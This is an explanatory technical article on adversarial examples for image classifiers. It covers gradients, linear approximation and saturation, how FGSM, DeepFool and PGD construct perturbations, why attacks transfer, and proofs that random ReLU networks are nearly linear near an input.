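# Linear approximation in adversarial attacks, and the limits set by saturating outputs

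## What do the terms gradient, linear approximation and saturation mean here?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large image collection, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then added a faint pattern of noise computed from the network itself, and GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the two pictures and notes that they look the same to a human.

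The noise changed each number in the image by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's own scale, which is roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change was made to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and would not show up in an 8-bit copy of the picture. OpenAI describes other adversarial images that still fool a classifier after being printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone. In one of them, the classifier identified a washer as a safe. According to MIT lecture notes, Szegedy and colleagues were the first to observe adversarial examples in deep networks. The notes illustrate them with a pig that a network classified as an airliner.

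Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, set three conditions for calling x′ an adversarial example to x. The distance between x and x′ must stay within a stated bound, a human must put both in the same meaningful class (pure noise does not qualify), and the model must classify x correctly and x′ incorrectly. These conditions don't require the change to be invisible, although Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that human observers often fail to notice it.

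### From an image to a probability

A network receives an image as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel, or three if the image is in colour. It passes them through a series of layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function called the activation function to the total. The results become the inputs to the next layer. A common activation function is the ReLU, max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

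The last layer usually has no activation function of its own. It produces numbers called logits, which can take any value, positive or negative. A larger logit means more support for its class. Designers add a final function to turn logits into values that can be read as probabilities, and the choice of function depends on the task.

For a yes-or-no question there is one logit z, and the usual choice is the sigmoid:

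σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives exactly 0.5, so predicting "yes" when the output is above 0.5 is the same as predicting "yes" when the logit is positive. Some networks make a yes-or-no prediction for every pixel, such as whether each pixel of a medical scan belongs to a tumour. They produce one logit per pixel and apply the sigmoid to each separately, so a scan of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 logits.

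When the network must choose one class out of many, as GoogLeNet does, the usual choice is the softmax, which turns the whole list of logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₘ)

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) calls the same function softargmax. Its output depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. With two classes, it reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between their logits.

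We can use the probabilities in the panda example to bound the gap between the two logits. Before the attack, "panda" had 57.7%, so "gibbon" had at most 42.3% and the panda logit was ahead by at least 0.3. After the attack, "gibbon" had 99.3% and "panda" at most 0.7%, so the gibbon logit was ahead by at least 4.9. Changing each input number by 0.007 therefore shifted the gap by more than 5.

### How large is a small change?

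Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes that the attacker adds to x. To call δ small one needs a norm, a rule that assigns a single size to a list of numbers. Two norms matter here:

- The ℓ∞ norm (also called the max norm) is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).

The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed for the attacker's perturbation δ, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in the chosen norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every pixel at once, as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the CIFAR-10 budget is 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The MNIST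 budget is much larger, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people can still read the digits after changes of about that size.

The same perturbation can be small in one norm but not in another, so a claim that a network withstands "perturbations of size ε" means little without a stated norm. If an attacker moves all n coordinates by ε, the ℓ∞ norm is ε however large the image is, while the ℓ2 norm is ε√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 1.74 could instead turn one black pixel white, which would use nearly all of that limit.

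### The gradient and the linear approximation

The derivative of a function of one number is its slope, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. A function of many numbers has a partial derivative for each input, which is the rate of change when only that input changes. The gradient, ∇f(x), is the list of these partial derivatives. It points in the direction in which f increases fastest per unit of ℓ2 distance.

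A network with several outputs has a gradient for each one. These gradients, stacked as rows, form the Jacobian matrix, J. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. With a single output, the Jacobian has one row, which is the gradient.

The Jacobian is what makes a prediction possible. If f is differentiable at x, then

f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ + r(δ)

This is the first-order Taylor expansion. The first two terms on the right are the linear approximation, a prediction of the output at x + δ that uses only the value and derivatives at x. The remainder r(δ) is the error in that prediction. Differentiability means that ‖r(δ)‖ / ‖δ‖ goes to 0 as δ shrinks, so for a small enough step the error is negligible compared with the step itself. How small the step must be depends on the function, and differentiability alone does not determine it.

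A toy example shows how the error of a linear approximation can grow with the size of the step. Suppose a logit is z = x₁² − 2x₂. At the input (1, 1), the logit is −1 and its gradient is (2, −2). If the input moves by (0.1, −0.1), the linear approximation gives −1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.6, and the true value is −0.59. If the input moves by (1, −1), the approximation gives 3, and the true value is 4. The second step is ten times as large as the first, and its error is a hundred times as large (1 compared with 0.01).

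The same pattern holds for smooth functions in general. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. If the gradient of a single output changes by at most M per unit of ℓ2 distance, then the remainder is at most (M/2)‖δ‖₂². Doubling the perturbation therefore doubles the predicted change but quadruples the bound on the remainder. The linear regime is the range of perturbation sizes over which the prediction stays accurate, and it is wider for functions with low curvature.

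Petersen and Zech prove that ReLU networks are exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions, whose graphs are made of flat pieces that meet at creases. As long as the perturbed input stays on the piece where it started, the linear approximation is exact. Error appears once the input crosses a crease, where the gradient changes abruptly. On the crease itself, the gradient may not exist.

### The loss and its gradient

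An attacker needs a single number to push up or down, and can use the loss from training, which measures how wrong an output is for a given correct answer. For a classifier, the standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The panda photograph had a loss of −ln 0.577, or about 0.55. After the attack, the network gave "panda" a probability of at most 0.7%, so the loss was at least 4.96.

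Engineers train a model by adjusting its weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda's noise, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to move every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Backpropagation computes it. The method rests on the chain rule, by which the Jacobian of one function applied after another is the product of their Jacobians. A network is a long chain of layers with the loss at the end, so the gradient at the input is a product with one factor per layer. Backpropagation works through the product from the loss end:

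1. Run the image through the network and keep each layer's intermediate results.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For softmax with the standard loss this is simply the probabilities minus the correct answer, where the correct class has 1 and all the others 0. For the panda logit it was 0.577 − 1 = −0.423, so raising that logit would have lowered the loss.
3. Multiply this list of numbers by the transposed Jacobian of the last layer, then by that of the layer before, and so on until the input.

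The result is one number per input coordinate. The attacker can read from its sign whether raising that coordinate would raise the loss, and from its size how steeply. The procedure carries only a list of numbers backwards, so it never multiplies two full matrices. Blondel and Roulet show that computing the gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the work of evaluating the function once, however many inputs there are. Standard software such as PyTorch does this automatically. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026), in its account of such frameworks, describes the general technique, reverse-mode automatic differentiation, as the basis of backpropagation. Anyone who can train a network can therefore get its input gradient with almost no extra effort.

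### Saturation

The sigmoid σ(z) is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at z = 0 and flattens out towards 1 on the right and 0 on the left. It equals 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.953 at z = 3, and about 0.998 at z = 6. Going from 0 to 3 adds about 0.453 to the output, but going from 3 to 6 adds only about 0.045. The left side mirrors the right, with σ(−3) at about 0.047 and σ(−6) at about 0.002.

A function saturates where it becomes nearly flat, so that even large changes in its input have little effect on its output. The softmax saturates when one logit is much larger than the rest, because its probability is then close to 1 and increasing the logit further barely changes it. Saturation also shrinks the gradient, since backpropagation multiplies by the function's slope, which is close to 0.

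Saturation can happen in two places. One is the hidden units, any of which may saturate if they use the sigmoid. Petersen and Zech describe how this affects training. The slopes multiply from layer to layer, and if every slope is below some number smaller than 1, the product shrinks exponentially with depth. This is the vanishing gradient problem. It gives designers a reason to avoid saturation, and Goodfellow and colleagues observe that people carefully tune sigmoid networks to spend most of their time in the "non-saturating, more linear regime". When hidden units do saturate, less of a small change in the image reaches the later layers, and the logits may barely move. The question then is whether the network has become harder to fool or only harder to differentiate.

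The sigmoid or softmax at the output acts on logits that the network has already computed. If an attack lowers a logit from 6 to 3, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953, but the logit is halfway to 0, where the probability is 0.5 and the answer flips. Whether the flat output protects the user depends on whether they rely on the probability or the yes-or-no answer, and on how far the attacker can move the logit.

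For an attack that relies on the gradient, we need to know the range of perturbation sizes over which the linear prediction holds for a real network. We also need to know whether passing the output through a nearly flat function limits what the attacker can do or only hides the gradient.

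## Why is a linear approximation enough to build an attack?

An attacker who can change each of 10,000 input numbers only slightly can still have a large total effect on the output if all the changes push it in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues based their 2014 explanation of adversarial examples on this observation, starting with a model that has no hidden layers.

### Many small changes add up

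Take a linear score z = w·x + b, where the dot product w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs and b is the bias. When the attacker adds a perturbation δ, the score changes by exactly

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The term wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε sign(w), and it raises the score by

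ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values, is the ℓ1 norm of w. To lower the score, the attacker flips every sign. If the weights have an average size of m, the change is εmn. The budget stays at ε, but the change in the score grows with n.

Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 0.05. Each input then contributes 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so the attack moves the logit by 5. If the logit starts at 2.5, the attack lowers it to −2.5, and the probability the sigmoid gives to "yes" falls from 0.924 to 0.076.

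Random noise of the same size barely changes the logit. If a coin flip decides the sign of each change, the contributions of +0.0005 and −0.0005 mostly cancel. Their total has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, so the logit would typically end up between 2.45 and 2.55. The attack shifts the logit by 100 times that standard deviation, only because the signs of its changes are chosen instead of random.

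Under an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one input leaves less for the others. For a given ℓ2 length, the dot product is largest when δ points along w, so the best perturbation is δ = εw/‖w‖₂ and the score moves by ε‖w‖₂. In the example ‖w‖₂ is 1, so an ℓ2 budget of 5 moves the logit by 5. This is the same perturbation as before, because changing 10,000 inputs by 0.05 each gives an ℓ2 length of 5, and the sign vector is parallel to w when all weights have the same size. With unequal weights the two attacks differ. For w = (3, 0.1), the ℓ∞ attacker changes both inputs equally, whereas the ℓ2 attacker changes the first 30 times as much as the second.

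In Goodfellow and colleagues' formula εmn, the damage grows in proportion to n only if the average weight m stays the same. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that m shrinks as n grows. Engineers start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, so that a unit's total has the same spread however many inputs feed it. The damage then grows like n/√n = √n. The weights of 0.01 in the example fit this rule, since 1/√10,000 = 0.01. With 40,000 inputs, the weights would be 0.005 and the attack would move the logit by 10, while random signs would still move it by about 0.05.

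Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows with √n for a wide class of untrained ReLU networks. To test whether this holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Vulnerability still grew with √n, although strong enough training against PGD attacks removed the growth.

Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds inputs without adding detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank detailed images to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They measured the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images. The √n rule predicts a 39-fold fall from the smallest size to the largest, because the largest images have 39 times as many inputs and the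 squared change should shrink in proportion. The measured change fell about 30-fold for an EfficientNet trained on adversarial examples to sort photographs of vegetable seeds, but only about 4-fold for an EfficientNet that relied on JPEG compression as its defence. Larger images made the attack easier in both cases, but the rate depended heavily on the network. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks.

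### From a linear score to a network

A network has no single list of weights that connects its input to its output, so the attacker uses the gradient instead. The linear approximation of the loss L is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

The attacker can't change L(x), which leaves the dot product ∇L(x)·δ to maximise. That is the problem already solved for the linear score, with ∇L(x) in place of w. Under an ℓ∞ budget the answer is

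δ = ε sign(∇L(x))

which is FGSM. The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖∇L(x)‖₁. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, give the corresponding formula for other ℓp norms and derive FGSM as the special case p = ∞.

This derivation doesn't guarantee that the network stays close to its linear approximation for perturbations as large as ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it probably does, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier, such as ReLUs and maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. In 2014 this was a hypothesis, and the evidence for it was the attack's success. Researchers later proved near-linearity for certain kinds of network.

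FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a linear score z with weights w. If the correct answer y is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the loss is ln(1 + e^(−yz)). This loss is curved in z, but it always rises as yz falls, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers yz the most. Since z is linear in the input, that perturbation is −εy sign(w). FGSM gives the same perturbation because the gradient of the loss is −yσ(−yz)w, and the factor σ(−yz) is always positive, so it doesn't change the signs.

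The linear approximation can greatly underestimate how much the loss rises. In the 10,000-input example, with y = 1 and a logit of 2.5, the loss starts at 0.079. The factor σ(−2.5) is 0.076, so the approximation predicts a rise of 0.076 × 5 = 0.38. The actual rise is 2.5. FGSM still finds the most harmful perturbation within the budget, even though the predicted rise is less than a sixth of the actual one.

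### The MNIST results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the attack on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misread 1.6% of clean images and 99% of attacked ones, with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At the same ε, a shallow softmax classifier, which computes ten linear logits and has no hidden layers, misread 99.9% of attacked digits with an average confidence of 79.3%. Maxout networks misread about 1% of clean digits, but the one they attacked misread 89.4% of attacked digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

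Non-linearity isn't necessary for adversarial examples, at least at this fairly large budget. The shallow classifier has nothing non-linear before its softmax, and it did worse than the deep network. Some researchers at the time suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1, but Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the inputs, so that ε is hard to compare with the others.

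*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also compares chosen signs with random ones. It describes two maxout networks trained on digits with random noise. For one, the noise was either +ε or −ε at each pixel, and for the other it was a random amount between the two. FGSM still fooled them on 86.2% and 90.4% of digits, respectively, about as often as it fooled the network trained without noise. Random noise has an average dot product of 0 with any fixed direction, so such training rarely includes a harmful perturbation.

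To examine the linearity more directly, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and recorded the maxout network's ten logits. Plotted against ε, the logits formed clearly straight pieces. The network classified the digit correctly only in a narrow band around the original image, and its wrong answers held over a wide range of ε. Straight pieces were inevitable because maxout units are piecewise linear, but their length is informative, since such a network could also have produced thousands of tiny segments with different slopes. The plot covers only one image, however.

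### Why one example can fool several networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even when the two have different designs or were trained on different images. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with the same dot product. On a linear account, δ needs only enough length and a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss. Many directions satisfy this, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions rather than small pockets. A perturbation built from one network's gradient should then work on any network whose gradient points in a roughly similar direction.

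The linear approximation gives an upper limit on the number of perpendicular directions that work as attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds once the loss rises by γ, the ℓ2 budget is ε, and g is the gradient of the loss. A direction u of length 1 works if ε(g·u) is at least γ. If u₁, …, uₖ are all perpendicular, the squares of their dot products with g add up to at most ‖g‖₂², so k can be at most (ε‖g‖₂/γ)². The smallest sufficient budget is γ/‖g‖₂, and an attacker with five times that budget has up to 25 perpendicular directions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a search for such directions based on the same first-order approximation. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the search found many, and a large percentage also fooled a second model.

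This still doesn't explain why two networks should have similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data. They tested the shallow softmax classifier on adversarial examples that fooled a deep maxout network, and it gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time. Among the examples that both models misclassified, they predicted the same wrong class in 84.6% of cases. For an RBF network, which is much less linear, the corresponding figure was 54.3%. With ten classes, 84.6% is far above chance. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis, but granted that the hypothesis doesn't account for every shared mistake.

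*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports experiments that linked transfer more closely to gradients. On handwritten digits, the smaller the angle between two models' gradients, the more similar the perturbations computed against each model. The angle gives only a relative measure, because the damage also depends on the size of the target's gradients.

Newer results give less support to the idea of one shared linear classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares which parts of the input different classifiers are sensitive to. The similarity was close to zero between ordinary classifiers, and attacks transferred poorly between them. It was consistently positive among adversarially trained classifiers (those trained on adversarial examples), and plain PGD transferred between them about as well as the strongest specialised transfer attack in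 the comparison. Networks trained on the same task can therefore have quite different sensitivities, and whether they share them seems to depend on how they were trained.

The claim about broad regions has held up better. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images for the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the network's predicted class changes. They then searched for the nearest boundary in a direction perpendicular to the first, then perpendicular to both, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. For an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond about the 50th direction.

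Perfectly flat boundaries couldn't produce this result. A classifier with ten linear logits has at most nine flat boundaries around an image, one for each wrong class. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, after nine steps of such a search every remaining direction would run parallel to all of these boundaries and never reach one. The 50 directions therefore support Goodfellow and colleagues' picture of broad regions, but there can be that many only if the boundaries bend.

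### DeepFool: stepping to the predicted boundary

FGSM fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the most harmful one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the problem around and looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. For a yes-or-no classifier that answers by the sign of f(x), the boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. If f is linear with weights w, the distance to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, and the shortest step that reaches it is

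δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

In the 10,000-input example with a logit of 2.5, this step has an ℓ2 length of 2.5 and changes each input by 0.025. That is half the ε of the earlier attack, which went twice as far as it needed to reach the boundary.

For a network, DeepFool proceeds as follows:

1. Compute f and its gradient at the current point.
2. Use the gradient in place of w and step to where the linear approximation equals 0.
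3. Check the network's answer. If it has not changed, return to step 1 from the new point.
4. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often end on the boundary instead of beyond it.

For example, if the logit is z = x₁² − 2x₂, its value at (2, 1) is 2 and its gradient is (4, −2), so DeepFool's first step leads to (1.6, 1.2). The linear approximation gives a logit of 0 there, but the true value is 0.16. A second step, using the gradient at the new point, reduces the logit to about 0.0013. This step is so accurate because it is short. Multiplying the total perturbation by 1.02 moves the point across the boundary, to a logit of about −0.035. DeepFool is in effect Newton's method, which solves an equation by following tangents, applied to f(x) = 0.

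With many classes, DeepFool linearises the gap between the current class's logit and each of the others. It divides each gap by the length of its gradient to predict the distance to each boundary, then steps to the nearest one. This greedy procedure doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation. On the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, it usually took fewer than three rounds.

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison favors DeepFool because FGSM is not designed to keep the ℓ2 norm small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also gave FGSM one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, when most images would have needed a smaller one. When they measured both attacks in the ℓ∞ norm on smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were about two to three times as large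 as DeepFool's.

### PGD: a new linear approximation at every step

PGD keeps FGSM's fixed budget but divides the move into small steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for ℓ∞ budgets, each step moves every coordinate by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss at the current point:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇L(xₜ)))

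The projection Π moves any coordinate that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the limit. On CIFAR-10, with brightness from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 and the step size to 2, and started from a random point within ε of the original image.

FGSM takes a single step using the signs of the gradient at x, so those signs must stay approximately correct all the way to x + δ. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step of size α, so the signs of each gradient must stay approximately correct only over that distance. If the score is exactly linear, the signs never change, and PGD with enough steps ends at the same point as FGSM. Any advantage of PGD over FGSM therefore comes from non-linearity within the budget.

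Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD, and it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. FGSM reduced this to 56.1%, PGD with 7 steps to 50.0%, and PGD with 20 steps to 45.8%. A single linear approximation therefore caused about three quarters of the drop in accuracy that 20 of them did. They also found that at smaller perturbation budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD.

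*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects to Goodfellow and colleagues' theory because PGD outperforms single-step attacks, and local non-linearity must matter if recomputing the gradient helps. This is a sound objection to the idea that one linear function describes the network across the whole perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues even found harmful perturbations whose dot product with the gradient at the original image is negative, so a linear approximation at that image would predict that they are harmless. But PGD still uses a linear approximation to choose each step, so the objection doesn't apply to using linear approximations to build attacks.

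### The right direction and the right size

FGSM and PGD with sign steps use only the sign of each gradient component, so multiplying the gradient by any positive number doesn't change these attacks. This is why FGSM could be exact for logistic regression even though the predicted rise in the loss was far too small.

The attack can work even if some of the signs are wrong. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, studied attackers who can't compute the gradient and have to estimate it from the network's outputs. They set a random 20% of the signs correctly, chose the rest at random, and took a single FGSM step with ε = 0.05. This made the network misclassify more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. On the linear account, such a poor estimate works because the effects of the random signs cancel while those of the correct signs add up. The attack therefore keeps about a fifth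 of its full effect. In the 10,000-input example, it would move the logit by about 1, which is 20 times the typical effect of fully random signs.

The gradient's direction also tends to change little from one step of an attack to the next. Ilyas and colleagues found that successive gradients along the path of a PGD attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This helps explain why a single FGSM step works as well as it does.

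Predicting whether an attack will succeed also requires the size of the gradient. Balda and colleagues divide the gap between the top two class scores by the dual norm of the gap's gradient, which is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ budget and the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget. The result is the smallest budget at which the linear approximation predicts a change of answer. In the 10,000-input example, it is 2.5/100 = 0.025 in the ℓ∞ norm. Such predictions can be useful for real networks when the budget is small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks in different ways and attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's loss gradient alone predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever training method they had used.

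DeepFool also depends on the size of the gradient, because it divides the value of f by that size to decide how far to step. It repeats the calculation until the classifier's answer changes, which corrects steps that are too short. If a step is too long, it crosses the boundary and DeepFool stops there with a larger perturbation than necessary. The choice of f can therefore matter a good deal. In the example with a logit of 2.5, DeepFool computes the exact distance of 2.5 when f is the logit. When f = σ(z) − 0.5, which uses the probability instead, it divides 0.424 by a slope of 0.070 and steps 6.05, more than twice as far as necessary, although the boundary and the direction are the same.

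## What has been proved about networks being nearly linear around an input?

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues suggested, without proof, that networks stay close to linear over the distance an attacker needs. Since 2020 mathematicians have proved this for several kinds of network with random weights, like those a network has before training. Their theorems also give the length of the step that changes the network's answer.

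### How steady must the gradient be?

Suppose a network answers yes or no by the sign of its logit f(x). If f were exactly linear, the shortest step to the other answer would have a length of |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, as in DeepFool. (All lengths in this section are ℓ2 lengths.) In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so the step may fail. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, give a condition that rules this out:

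‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖ ≪ ‖∇f(x)‖ for every v no longer than about |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖

The gradient must change by no more than a small fraction of its length within a ball around x. The radius of this ball is roughly the distance at which the linear approximation predicts a flip.

The condition is sufficient because the total change in f is the sum of many tiny changes along the step, each of which depends on the gradient at that point. If the gradient never differs from its starting value by more than a third of the starting gradient's length, the true change is at least two thirds of the predicted one. For a step of twice the predicted distance, the predicted change is 2|f(x)|, so the true change is at least 1.33|f(x)|, which is enough to flip the sign.

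The condition doesn't guarantee a small perturbation, which also requires |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ to be small compared with ‖x‖. This ratio is usually small enough for a random linear function of many inputs. For f(x) = w·x, it equals ‖x‖ |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between w and x. In d dimensions, the squared cosines between x and any d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average 1/d. For a random w, |cos θ| is therefore about 1/√d, and the ratio is about ‖x‖/√d.

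An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has d = 150,528 numbers, and √d is about 388. The distance is therefore about 1/388, or 0.26%, of the input's length. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each number by less than one step of an 8-bit file. DeepFool's average of 0.19% on GoogLeNet is of the same order, but GoogLeNet is neither linear nor random, so the agreement may be partly luck.

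### Fully connected networks

In a fully connected network, every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The theorems assume that each weight is drawn independently, usually from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. The input x is fixed before the draw and usually has length √d, so that its coordinates have a typical size of 1 and the logit has a typical size of about 1. Such a theorem holds for most networks at a given input, so a particular network may have some inputs where the theorem's conclusion is false.

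*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first such result for ℓ2 distance and a large class of networks. The proof assumes ReLU units, a fixed number of layers, and far fewer units in each layer than in the one before. For most such networks, continuously following the gradient flips the answer after a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor. This attack resembles PGD with extremely small steps and no projection.

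At any point, the gradient of a ReLU network is the product of its weight matrices with the inactive units removed. A short move switches off only a few of the clearly active units, so Daniely and Schacham could show that the gradient has at least a certain length everywhere near x. A path that follows the gradient therefore lowers |f| steadily until the sign changes. Their proof doesn't establish the condition above, because the gradient may change direction along the way, and a single straight step might not change the sign.

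Daniely and Schacham also trained networks of 2 to 8 layers to tell handwritten even digits from odd ones. They scaled the digits so that ‖x‖/√d was 1, and gradient descent fooled the networks on most of 1,000 digits by moving each one a distance of a few units. Every hidden layer had 100 neurons, so the attack worked without the shrinking layers that the proof requires. They conjectured that shrinking layers were unnecessary and that convolutional networks would behave the same way.

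### A single step, and three scales of distance

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, replaced the path with one step for networks with a single hidden layer. The layer may have more units than there are inputs, as long as their number doesn't grow exponentially with d. With a smooth activation function and an input of length √d, three facts hold for most networks:

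- The logit f(x) has a size of about 1.
- The gradient has a length of about 1.
- The curvature is at most about 1/√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

The predicted distance to the boundary is therefore about 1. Over a distance R, the gradient changes by at most about a fraction R/√d of its length, which is roughly 0.26% for an ImageNet-sized input and R = 1. The curvature is small because each hidden unit bends f only along its own weight vector, and the units have random directions and signs, so their effects mostly cancel.

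Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three scales of perturbation around x:

- At the macroscopic scale, the perturbation is comparable in length to the input itself, √d. Here f may be very complicated, and the theorem doesn't describe it.
- At the mesoscopic scale, the perturbation is much shorter than √d. Here f is essentially linear. A step of length 1, which is enough to flip the answer, falls well within this range when d is large.
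- At the microscopic scale, the perturbation is much shorter than 1. This scale needs separate treatment only for ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

The jumps are harmless because each comes from one unit among many. By a rough calculation, a fixed perturbation of length 1 on an ImageNet-sized input switches about 1 hidden unit in 1,200, which changes the gradient by about 4% of its length. This change is larger than in the smooth case but still far below a third. The theorem is stronger because it bounds the change for all perturbations of a given length at once, including those an attacker chooses after seeing the weights.

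For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues note that an attacker can do without the gradient at x by stepping along the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by the unit's output weight. About half the units are active at a typical input, so the gradient there contains about half the terms of this sum. The same direction therefore works for many inputs, with the sign of the step chosen according to the network's output.

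Experiments on random networks tested the theory, using 100 draws of the weights and 100 inputs for each draw. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 input dimensions and 50 hidden units, a single gradient step flipped the answer every time. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly, but the sizes needed to flip every answer appeared to grow with depth.

### Deeper networks

Bartlett and colleagues proved the single-step result for ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The layers may widen or narrow, as long as the narrowest isn't extremely narrow compared with the widest. They split the difference between the gradients at two nearby inputs into one term per layer, each coming from the units that switch on or off in that layer. They showed that every term is small throughout a ball much larger than the step requires. The perturbation's length still shrinks like ‖x‖/√d, but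 the constant in their bound grows exponentially with the number of layers.

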